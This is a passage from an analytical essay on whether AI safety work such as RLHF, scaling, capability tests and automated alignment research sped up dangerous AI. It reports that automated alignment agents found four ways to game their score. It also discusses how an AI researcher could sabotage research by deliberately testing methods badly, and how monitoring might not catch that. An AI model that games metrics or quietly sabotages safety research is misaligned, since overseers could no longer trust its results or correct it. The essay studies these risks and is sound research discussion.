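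Later studies support some of this. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between a general capability index and people's preferences on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) across 69 models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found mixed results for R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models. The headline score was also a bad measure of safety, because a model that called every record unsafe would have scored higher than five of the 21 models tested.

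Bigger models are not safer in every way. Claude Opus 4.8 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but had a slightly worse average harm score on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests advice to people in difficult circumstances. Several benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gave early signs that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Safety researchers can do more good on problems like these because scaling won't solve them.

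### Test results and decisions

Defenders of capability tests say that governments and the public can't respond to dangers they don't know about. In the clearest example, Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities led the Trump administration to change its policy on new models. Anthropic didn't need to give rival developers a new benchmark to achieve this.

A second case is less certain. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress, defined as roughly double the fastest earlier pace. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*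 (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's assessment mattered, but Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimate was also too uncertain to settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and says the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

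Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence, but the public couldn't check most of the reasons for METR's warning.

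## Using AI to automate alignment research

The speed-up that METR looked for at Anthropic comes largely from AI systems helping to build their successors. Anthropic wants the same systems to help make those successors safe. The plan is to have today's AI do alignment research, use the results to align a more capable model, and then give that model the same job. Jan Leike, who worked on the first RLHF experiments, has advocated this for many years. This case is still in progress, unlike the release of ChatGPT or the founding of DeepMind, and whether it does more good than harm may depend on choices companies haven't made yet.

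The main reason for the plan is that human researchers may soon be too slow. If automation greatly speeds up capabilities research but not safety research, safety will fall further behind. Lermen (2026) quotes forecasts from inside the companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects something like an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Company leaders have reasons to sound ambitious, but in an interview study that Lermen cites, 20 of 25 leading researchers from industry and academia called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

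### Three conditions

Sam Marks of Anthropic sets out three conditions for the plan to work. The current system must not take over, must not sabotage the research, and must be good enough at the research to ensure that its successor also meets all three conditions.

The last condition means the argument can be applied again to each new system. People would only have to align one fairly modest system, which would align the next, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. But every handover has to succeed. If each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is 59%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 95%.

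The conditions are also hard to meet together. A weak model is unlikely to take over but may not be much use as a researcher, so the plan needs a period in which models are good enough to align their successors but not yet dangerous. Sabotage is hard to rule out because most research fails. If a model reports that a promising safety method didn't work, the method may have been bad, or the model may have deliberately tested it badly. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog think companies should deal with this problem soon. They think the models that could automate much of AI research may be only a couple of years away, and that these models would also take on the first important alignment projects without close human help.

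### The objection that the skills are the same

Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that training a model for alignment research is "obviously extremely similar" to training it for capabilities research. Both kinds of research involve writing code, designing experiments, interpreting results and having good ideas about what to try next. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, has made much the same objection. If they are right, training models to do alignment research also speeds up the AI development it is supposed to make safe.

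Ngo thinks that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They would have wanted AI that could think carefully about difficult concepts, and building it would have produced one of the biggest capability gains of the decade.

Ngo also has a more specific worry about *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge. He expects the next big bottleneck to be training models on tasks that can't be graded automatically, and scalable oversight would help remove it. He predicts that the new methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones reliably.

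Defenders of the plan reply that companies will use AI labour for capabilities research whatever safety researchers do, so safety research must get its share. That is a strong argument for using AI systems to do alignment research once they exist, but a weaker one for training them to be better at it, which is what Ngo mainly objects to. If alignment and capabilities research take nearly the same skills, as Ngo thinks, ordinary capabilities work will produce models that are good at both, and safety researchers can use those without any special training. The case for special training is stronger if Ngo is wrong and the skills differ, because the training is then worth more and does less to speed up capabilities.

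### What automated researchers have done so far

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an experiment in which copies of Claude worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, a problem in scalable oversight. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model stands in for a future AI that knows more than they do. The aim is for the strong model to use its full abilities even though its teacher often gives it wrong answers.

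The researchers scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*:

*PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

The *ceiling* here is the strong model's best possible performance. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student scores 0 for getting 60% and 1 for getting 80%.

The experiment began with nine copies of Claude, which could propose ideas, test them and analyse the results. According to Up to Speed's summary of Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 454*, they reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 total hours of research. Human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. In the example above, the student would get 79.4% of the questions right at a PGR of 0.97 and 64.6% at 0.23.

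This is an impressive result on a real research problem, but the problem suited AI unusually well. A computer could calculate the score, so the agents could try an idea, check whether the score rose and try again. Much of alignment research has no such score. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that the agents also found four ways to game the score, and that Anthropic's own researchers identified designing reliable measures as the bottleneck. The blog concludes that automation has moved the hard part of alignment research rather than solved it. That seems too dismissive, since people who no longer have to run every experiment have more time to design measures, though the blog is right that somebody has to notice the cheating.

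The choice of problem also fits Ngo's prediction. Getting a strong model to perform well when its teacher is often wrong would help people supervise superhuman AI, but also help a company train a better product on tasks its staff can't grade.

In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. These are better targets for differential progress because *Safetywashing* suggests that ordinary scaling doesn't reliably fix sycophancy or weakness to jailbreaks. But the benchmarks are public, and an automated researcher told to raise the scores may teach a model to pass the tests without making it more honest.

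### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

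This measures how fast the models improved, but how much of the improvement came from AI is a judgement. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own models had given an effect this large by November less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who studies the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

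Lifland and colleagues now think an AI system better at AI research than the best human teams will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Cotra explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold either by observing that the pace has doubled or by expecting it to double, provided that AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. Anthropic relied partly on its expectations when it said in November that it had met the threshold, so its statement doesn't confirm that current models have already doubled the pace, though they may have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk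 of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No public evidence traces any of this acceleration to safety projects. METR's published figures don't show how much each stage of training contributed, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that might have helped establish this. The acceleration also began in late 2025, months before Anthropic published its experiment with automated alignment researchers. It more likely happened because Claude became generally better at programming and research, which Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to pursue. Automated alignment research may still have contributed, but for now the claim that it makes things worse is mostly a prediction.

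### Share, transfer and checking

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own published figures, safety work took about 6% of the computing the company spent on AI research and development in one week of July, while research driven by AI took about 12%. The 6% may understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the split. METR had planned to check it, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, according to Bot Mutiny.

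The share needed depends on how much skills transfer between safety and capabilities research. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of research a month, and people do another 10 units of safety research that AI can't speed up. Dangerous AI is 20 months away, and only AI labour brings it closer. A project then makes the AI systems 50% better at safety research. If half of that gain transfers, they also become 25% better at capabilities research, and dangerous AI arrives after 16 months instead of 20.

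If 6% of AI labour goes to safety, then without the project the world would do (10 + 6) × 20 = 320 units of safety research before dangerous AI arrives. With the project it would do (10 + 9) × 16 = 304, so the project does harm. If the share is 20%, the project raises the total from 600 units to 640, so it helps. The table shows the change in total safety research for other combinations.

| Share of AI labour spent on safety | 20% of the gain transfers | 50% transfers | 80% transfers | Break-even transfer rate |
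|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | +8% | −5% | −15% | 38% |
| 20% | +21% | +7% | −5% | 67% |
| 50% | +29% | +13% | +1% | 83% |

The project improves only the safety research that AI does, but an earlier deadline reduces the human research as well. The project therefore breaks even when the transfer rate equals the fraction of all safety research that AI does, which in the first row is 6 out of 16, or 38%. If the transfer rate is as high as Ngo's "extremely similar" implies, a company would have to devote most of its AI labour to safety before training models for alignment research did more good than harm. Devoting a larger share to safety also helps directly, because it takes labour away from capabilities. Raising the share from 6% to 20% would by itself delay dangerous AI from month 20 to about month 23.

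The example treats research as if it needed only labour. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace, because experiments also need computing, which hasn't grown to match, and good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. Safety research that needs little computing could therefore gain more from AI labour than capabilities research does. If labour and computing matter equally, ten times the labour with the same computing gives 3.2 times the research. If labour matters three times as much as computing, it gives 5.6 times. However, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and in its November tests, all the evaluations that models designed were useless. AI may be best at the parts of safety research that most resemble capabilities research.

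All these calculations also depend on the AI's safety research being correct. If people can rely on only half of it, the 20% share with 50% transfer no longer helps, since (10 + 10) × 20 and (10 + 15) × 16 both equal 400 units. False results that people believe would be worse than no results, because they might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

Some alignment results are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof, and a second team can repeat an experiment. But the plan eventually depends on arguments that a training method will still work on a model far more capable than any that exists, and those arguments are much harder to check.

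People also have less and less time to check the work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This figure itself comes from Claude. One copy studied how staff did several hundred kinds of task, and another graded how automated each one was. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to a person. Those checks look for dangerous actions, so an agent that quietly did poor safety research might never trigger them.

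## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, people who wanted to make AI safer did something that may have brought dangerous AI closer. The table compares the cases, and its fifth column covers only acceleration, not the net effect.

| Case | Stated aim | Supposed route to harm | Who else would have done it | Evidence of acceleration | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
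| Human feedback (RLHF) | Train models on human judgement, as a step towards supervising stronger AI | Made chatbots easier to sell and helped start a boom | Other chatbot developers, but the closest also employed safety researchers | Strong that it improved products, moderate on timing | Imitation gave part of the gain, and others would have found the rest |
| Scaling language models | Get models strong enough to study | Showed rivals that size works | Large technology companies, perhaps a year or two later | Strong | More time with nearly dangerous models, and a safer kind of AI |
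| Warnings about AGI | Alert people to the danger | Inspired founders and found them money | Other founders, perhaps one to three years later | Moderate | Without warnings, people would face the same dangers less prepared |
| Safety-minded companies | Put careful people at the frontier | Added competitors to a race | Existing rivals in Anthropic's case, unclear in OpenAI's | Strong for OpenAI, moderate for Anthropic | They can study the best models and push for common rules |
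| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside models | Gives designers ideas | Engineers with similar tools | Well documented but small | Safety may need it more than capabilities do |
| Capability tests | Reveal dangerous abilities early | Give developers a target | The developers themselves, within months | Weak | Governments can't respond to dangers they don't know about |
| Automated alignment research | Help safety keep pace | Trains the skills that speed up AI | Companies, for commercial reasons | Strong for AI research in general, none for safety projects | Capabilities research will use AI labour anyway |

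### When "someone else would have done it" works

In every case, defenders argue in some form that others would have done the work anyway. One critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it was going to happen, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his first point also means that work others would have done later still speeds up AI, though by less. It causes no acceleration only if they would have done it at the same time.

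Christiano also thought people should expect safety researchers to account for little of the total progress, because there are so few of them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the ratio of capabilities researchers to AGI safety researchers at about 300 to 1. If everyone contributed equally, the safety researchers would bring AI forward by a little over a day each year. This estimate is a sensible starting point for a typical researcher, but a bad guide to Amodei or Irving, who helped decide what their companies would build. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

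The argument that others would have done the work anyway is strongest when they had their own reasons to do it. OpenAI wanted a hard maths test and H3's designers wanted a faster language model, and neither goal depended on concern about AGI.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, is a rough test of the argument. Ngo understands that a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream, and didn't publicize it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Another person in the discussion of *What just happened?* had pressed the open-source group EleutherAI not to publicize it either. That person now doubts that this made a difference and isn't sure they would do it again. Other people did popularize the method, as the argument predicts. But they took a while, so the silence may have delayed its spread by some months,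 unless nobody would have paid attention to an early announcement.

### When it is circular

The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway becomes circular when that someone else is relying on it too. In 2022 OpenAI was building ChatGPT, DeepMind had Sparrow and Anthropic had Claude, and all three groups included researchers who gave safety reasons for their work. Ngo doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. The people most likely to do it were at the other two companies. Habryka made the same objection in 2023, when Christiano named Schulman as a likely replacement.

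One way to check for this is to exclude everyone who might have held back for the same reasons, then ask who remains and how far behind they were. In 2022 that leaves Google's LaMDA, a chatbot trained without RLHF, and Character.AI, a company started by former Google engineers. Character.AI's chatbots had impressed some of Christiano's readers by early 2023, though nobody in that discussion knew whether they used human feedback. So popular chatbots were probably coming anyway, but it is much less clear that anyone else was about to release one as good as ChatGPT.

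It is also hard to decide whom to cross off. Ngo says mainstream safety researchers see the danger as coming from anyone who works on capabilities, whereas safety staff at Anthropic see it as coming from anyone who does so elsewhere. People who draw the line the second way will never count their own colleagues as part of the problem. A very broad line is also unrealistic, because a researcher who declines a project can influence friends, colleagues and perhaps a few admirers at other companies, but not the whole industry.

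The argument has become more accurate over time, partly because people acted on it. According to *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. A year later Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped in 2025, others could have taken over fairly quickly. That is weak evidence about 2019, because Meta and xAI were copying a method that OpenAI had already shown to work, which is much easier than betting on an unproven one.

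### Counting benefits and harms in the same way

Even when someone else really would have done the same work, people often account for this on only one side of the calculation. Suppose a new training method would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and bring dangerous AI three months closer, compared with a world where nobody ever invented it. If a rival would have invented it soon afterwards, inventing it first brings dangerous AI forward by only one month. But the world would also have had the method in time without you, so the extra safety benefit is just what researchers learn from having it early, say 0.05 points. If each lost month adds an illustrative 0.1 points of risk, pairing either benefit with either number of months gives four possible answers.

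| | Harm, ignoring the rival | Harm, allowing for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit, ignoring the rival** | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| **Benefit, allowing for the rival** | −0.25 | −0.05 |

A defender who treats the benefit as unique and the harm as inevitable gets +0.4. A critic can make the opposite mistake, treating the harm as unique and the benefit as inevitable, and get −0.25. Having the method is worth +0.2, but the net effect of inventing it slightly before the rival is −0.05. The fact that the rival would have invented it anyway therefore doesn't always help the defence, because it can remove more of the benefit than of the harm.

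It can be legitimate to discount the two sides differently. For example, the rival might have used the method without studying how it fails, or kept the results secret. If the safety team's version cuts the risk by an extra 0.2 points for reasons like these, the answer becomes +0.15. Christiano's phrase "in a different way" is therefore important, but a defender has to say what the difference was.

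### Whether the work did more harm than good

Ngo mainly criticizes how people reasoned, and he isn't confident that acceleration was bad for the world. Marks thinks this leaves out the part that people should use to decide what to do next.

Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, so he is close to the ideal reader for Ngo's argument. Going through the history, he agreed with Christiano's choices one after another, and he said that if they turned out to have made things worse, he wouldn't argue that "this time will be different". But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had made things worse, because nobody had properly counted the benefits. For example, if each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, even a slightly more honest or useful model could matter a great deal.

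Ngo replied that a full count would depend on counterfactuals nobody can reliably judge. That is consistent with his doubts about measuring the harm, but it means Marks can't use Ngo's history to decide whether to change jobs. Marks is right that the accounts are incomplete. Several people in these debates have estimated how many months of acceleration the work caused, but none has estimated how much risk it removed. That reduction may not have been large. Christiano was disappointed by what followed RLHF, and Potts, a supporter of interpretability, had no safety success to cite.

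Others had doubts well before Ngo's history appeared. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 for the research organization FAR AI. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three complained that the field was too close to these companies. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, though he wasn't sure how far the field was responsible. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention.

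Other complaints were more common. Nine interviewees said the field relied too much on abstract arguments, and eight found it too insular. McLean warns that these figures only show who raised each point, so the other 12 didn't necessarily approve of the companies. He chose people partly for seniority and variety and partly because he could reach them, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Ngo was one of the 17, so the interviews aren't entirely independent support for his view. They do show that the worry was respectable among senior researchers a year or so after ChatGPT came out, but not that most of them shared it.

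### Ngo's explanation

If the work did backfire, it did so even though the people involved were clever and had thought about the danger more than almost anyone. Ngo's explanation is that people who judge a project by its distant consequences can imagine many possible futures, and can easily favour those in which the project looks good. A salary, prestige or the wish to matter can encourage this without any conscious dishonesty. Colleagues could have corrected the bad arguments, but Ngo thinks they were too afraid of criticizing powerful people.

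He includes himself, saying he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. He also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the lack of criticism of AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His account is unusually frank, but it is weaker evidence of other people's motives than of his own.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described a different kind of pressure. They recalled that from 2018 the company guided researchers to dismiss existential risk as science-fiction alarmism when asked about it, and that changing this took months of internal lobbying. This helps explain why researchers said so little in public, but it doesn't show that they were fooling themselves.

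### Three other explanations

One reader thought motivated reasoning explained less than Ngo believed and that people simply disagreed about hard questions. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable. Someone who cares more about how good the future is than about whether humanity survives may accept more risk for a better one. Their reasons can look like excuses to people who don't share these assumptions.

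Capabilities may also be easier to advance than alignment. Suppose a team spends 80% of its effort on alignment and 20% on capabilities, but a day of capabilities work produces ten times as much progress. The team will produce 200 units of progress in capabilities for every 80 in alignment, even if everyone is honest. Christiano replied to a version of this point that easy progress also speeds up ordinary capabilities researchers, so it doesn't increase the safety researchers' share of the acceleration. His reply addresses that share, but it doesn't explain why the safety researchers' own work produced more capabilities than safety.

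Commercial demand could produce the same pattern by selection. Safety researchers suggested many ideas, and companies funded the ones that made models do what users wanted. RLHF went into products used by hundreds of millions of people, while debate and iterated amplification remained research topics. Judging safety research by the ideas that reached products makes it seem more commercial than it was. RLHF's commercial appeal was obvious early on. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, remarked that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested" because the method let a much smaller model do as well as a much larger one.

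Demand also affects which researchers succeed. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies AI safety, says that at a retreat in early 2023 its members discussed giving language models space to think and better software for acting as agents. They decided not to write up any of these ideas because doing so would obviously advance capabilities. Kulveit says a group earns "~zero credit for steps not taken", and that for some time his had trouble raising money and keeping staff. A field that rewards people this way will gradually fill with researchers who didn't hold back such work. Kulveit thinks the rewards also distort people's beliefs, so his account partly supports Ngo's.

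### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Lukas, the reader who objected to the word "pessimization", suggested two ways to show that people were rationalizing. Ngo could show that any honest accounting would have rejected the work, or that the arguments were so bad or changed so much that self-deception explained them better. Ngo said he couldn't do the first and was attempting the second. Lukas wasn't convinced that Christiano's defence of RLHF met the second standard.

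If Ngo is right, we would expect people to change their justifications but keep their plans, and to be slow to leave prestigious jobs. Altman's warnings about a computing overhang, followed by his plan to build chip factories, fit the first prediction well. On the second, another reader objected that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organization doing theoretical research. Ngo answered that the rewards of working at an AI company diminish after a few years, so departures are not very surprising. That may be true, but if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

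People who disagree honestly should say what would change their minds, then act on it when it happens. Marks has publicly said what would change his. He also offers a test of his motives. If he would be happy for every AI developer to have his research, he isn't mainly trying to help Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, which may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull or depends on confidential details, but some makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who want to win the commercial race.

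If capabilities are simply easier, the same imbalance should appear among researchers who have little money at stake. The history of H3 fits this prediction, since a mostly academic group turned a safety team's finding into a better language model within nine months. If commercial demand is the main cause, the imbalance should be largest in work that sells. This also seems true, since RLHF and scaling apparently sped up AI far more than interpretability did.

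Difficulty and demand together could explain most of the pattern without anyone deceiving themselves. They explain WebGPT less well, because a colleague told the people involved that their safety argument was bad and the project went ahead on that argument anyway. Motivated reasoning is more plausible there, though some of them may just have disagreed with the colleague. The best evidence would be private notes from the time, especially any that recorded what people expected before they knew the outcome.

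### Commercial pull, replaceability and reversibility

Commercial incentives affect the benefits of safety work as well as the harms. A reader called Raemon argued that companies will fix any problem that is easy to see and bad for business, so a safety researcher who fixes it first mostly helps them reach the next model sooner. Marks partly agrees, saying that companies can often move other staff onto alignment work that improves their products. But someone replied to Raemon that a company may care enough about a problem to work on it even if the world doesn't care enough to pause until it is solved, so a visible problem can still get too little attention. Raemon's argument is strongest for work on making chatbots helpful. It is much weaker for work on detecting a model that hides its intentions, because a company could profit from such a model for years without noticing the deception.

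If the guesses in the table are roughly right, a few introductions, emails and investments mattered more than most research papers because they were harder to replace.

Some of the cases are much harder to undo than others. Epoch AI can insist on better terms in its next contract, and a laboratory can keep its next interpretability result private. But nobody can unpublish the scaling laws, and when OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, he was back within a week. Companies have enormous commercial incentives to automate alignment research, but many of the important decisions about it can still be reversed. Anthropic, for example, could give safety a larger share of its research computing next month. Its mistakes will be harder to correct once it relies on AI systems to check the research as well as do it.

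## Whether uncertainty about sign grows with causal distance

In most of the seven cases, the first step went roughly as planned. Human feedback did train language models to do what people wanted, larger models did become strong enough to study, and the warnings about AGI did reach powerful people. But these successes later had effects that the people behind them hadn't wanted. This suggests that the sign of an effect gets harder to predict as its *causal distance* grows, meaning the number of uncertain steps between an action and the outcome it is meant to affect. Two simple models show how quickly the difficulty could grow.

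### A chain of steps

Suppose a project affects the risk of catastrophe through a chain of *n* steps. Each step either keeps the project's influence pointing the intended way, with probability *p*, or reverses it. A warning about AGI might persuade a politician to support regulation, for example, or convince them that their country has to build AGI first. If the steps are independent,

*chance of a good result = 1/2 + (2p − 1)^n / 2*

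Two reversals cancel out. If a warning starts a race and the race then frightens governments into a treaty, the warning has done good. The result is good whenever the number of reversals is even. With two steps and *p* = 0.9, both steps keep the direction 81% of the time and both reverse it 1% of the time, so the result is good 82% of the time.

Longer chains are easier to analyze using the *edge*, the chance of a good result minus the chance of a bad one, which is zero when the two are equally likely. One step with *p* = 0.9 has an edge of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each further step multiplies the edge by 0.8.

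| Chance that each step keeps its direction | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 56% | 52% | 50.05% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50.4% | 50.02% | 50.00% |

The odds of a good result fall very fast when the steps are only moderately reliable. If each step has a 75% chance of going as planned, a five-step plan is only slightly more likely to do good than harm. In the ten-step chain with *p* = 0.9, everything goes as planned only 35% of the time. In about another 20% of cases, the result is good because reversals cancel out.

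### Side effects that pile up

The other model starts with a certain direct benefit, *b*, and adds *k* independent side effects. Each side effect is as likely to be good as bad and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of *s*. For a bell-shaped total,

*chance of a good result = Φ(b / (s√k))*

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above the average. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. The square root appears because independent side effects partly cancel, so the combined spread of nine is only three times the spread of one. If *b* equals *s*, the chance of a good result is 84% with one side effect, 69% with four, 63% with nine and 54% with a hundred.

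The two models give different expected values, meaning the average outcome weighted by probability. In the chain, the expected effect shrinks along with the edge. A ten-step project with *p* = 0.9 keeps 11% of its full value, so its stakes must be more than seven times as large to match a one-step project. In the side-effects model, the expected value stays at *b* however many side effects there are, because they average zero. Suppose *b* and *s* are both 0.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk and there are nine side effects. The project does harm 37% of the time, but the average gain when it helps is 0.56 points and the average loss when it harms is 0.41, so the expected value is still +0.2.

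A project can be well worth doing even if its chance of helping is close to one half. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.02 points, or 1.6 million lives saved in a world of 8 billion people. But if the real odds are 49 to 51, the expected result is 1.6 million lives lost, and nobody can measure the odds that finely for something that happens only once.

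### Where the models go wrong

Side effects may shrink with causal distance. If each is half the size of the one before, their combined spread never exceeds 1.15 times *s*, and the chance of a good result stays above 80% however many side effects there are.

Steps or side effects may also be correlated, which matters in opposite ways in the two models. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a competent government makes every step in a chain hold, and that otherwise each step is a coin toss. Each step still holds 90% of the time, but the chance of a good result is 90% for a chain of any length. Side effects that tend to be good or bad together cancel less. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a good result with nine side effects is 56% instead of 63%.

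People can also notice and undo some of the reversals. If they undo half, *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and a ten-step chain has a 67% chance of ending well instead of 55%. This requires evidence of trouble while there is still time to act. Lightcone closed its offices once Habryka came to doubt them, but the AGI companies he regretted had already existed for years.

Many steps also have no effect. If each of five steps preserves the direction of a project's effect 70% of the time, ends the effect 25% of the time and reverses it 5% of the time, the project has no effect in 76% of cases, a good one in 18% and a bad one in 6%. It is therefore about three times as likely to help as to harm.

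The number of steps also depends on how detailed the description is. One step at 90% is equivalent to two at about 95%, so counting steps is useful only for comparing projects whose steps are about equally risky.

### The cases by number of steps

This table makes a rough count for the seven cases, following the route by which each was supposed to reduce risk.

| Case | What had to happen | Steps | First step that failed or is still in doubt |
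|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A test reveals a danger; somebody responds well | 2 | The response |
| Interpretability | Researchers understand a model; they build a tool that catches danger; developers use it | 3 | The tool |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Models learn from people's judgements; researchers extend this to work people can't judge; developers use it on dangerous systems | 3 | The extension |
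| Scaling language models | Larger models arrive; researchers learn to make them safe; the methods work on stronger models; developers use them | 4 | Learning to make them safe |
| Safety-minded companies | The company reaches the frontier; it stays careful; rivals or governments follow; what they adopt works | 4 | Staying careful |
| Warnings about AGI | People listen; they accept the danger as well as the promise; they choose work that helps; it succeeds; developers use it | 5 | Choosing work that helps |
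| Automated alignment research | AI does the research; people can tell whether it is right; the next model is safe | 3 for each new model | Telling whether it is right |

The record partly fits the models. The evidence of acceleration is strong for scaling and for the founding of OpenAI, which both needed four steps to improve safety, and weak for capability tests, which need two. But RLHF and interpretability both need three, and commercial demand explains the difference in evidence between them better than causal distance does.

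The harm also tended to have a shorter causal path than the benefit. A better chatbot attracts customers within months, but the main safety benefit of human feedback depended on research that was years away. The harm in these cases was mostly a by-product of the first step succeeding, whereas the chain model attributes harm to a step going wrong.

These cases also can't test the models properly. The models predict how often projects will turn out well overall, and nobody knows with much confidence whether any of the seven did more good than harm. The seven aren't a fair sample either, since people discuss them because they suspect harm. Most of the plans ran into trouble at the second step, so they provide little evidence about what happens at the fifth or tenth.

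### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have a version of this problem that applies to everything people do. In 2000 James Lenman argued that we can't use consequences to decide what to do, because the ones we can't foresee are so much larger than the ones we can. He thought this undermined any moral theory that judges actions by their results. Suppose a doctor saves a pregnant woman's life, and centuries later one of her descendants is Hitler. Even trivial actions can have such effects, because a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives.

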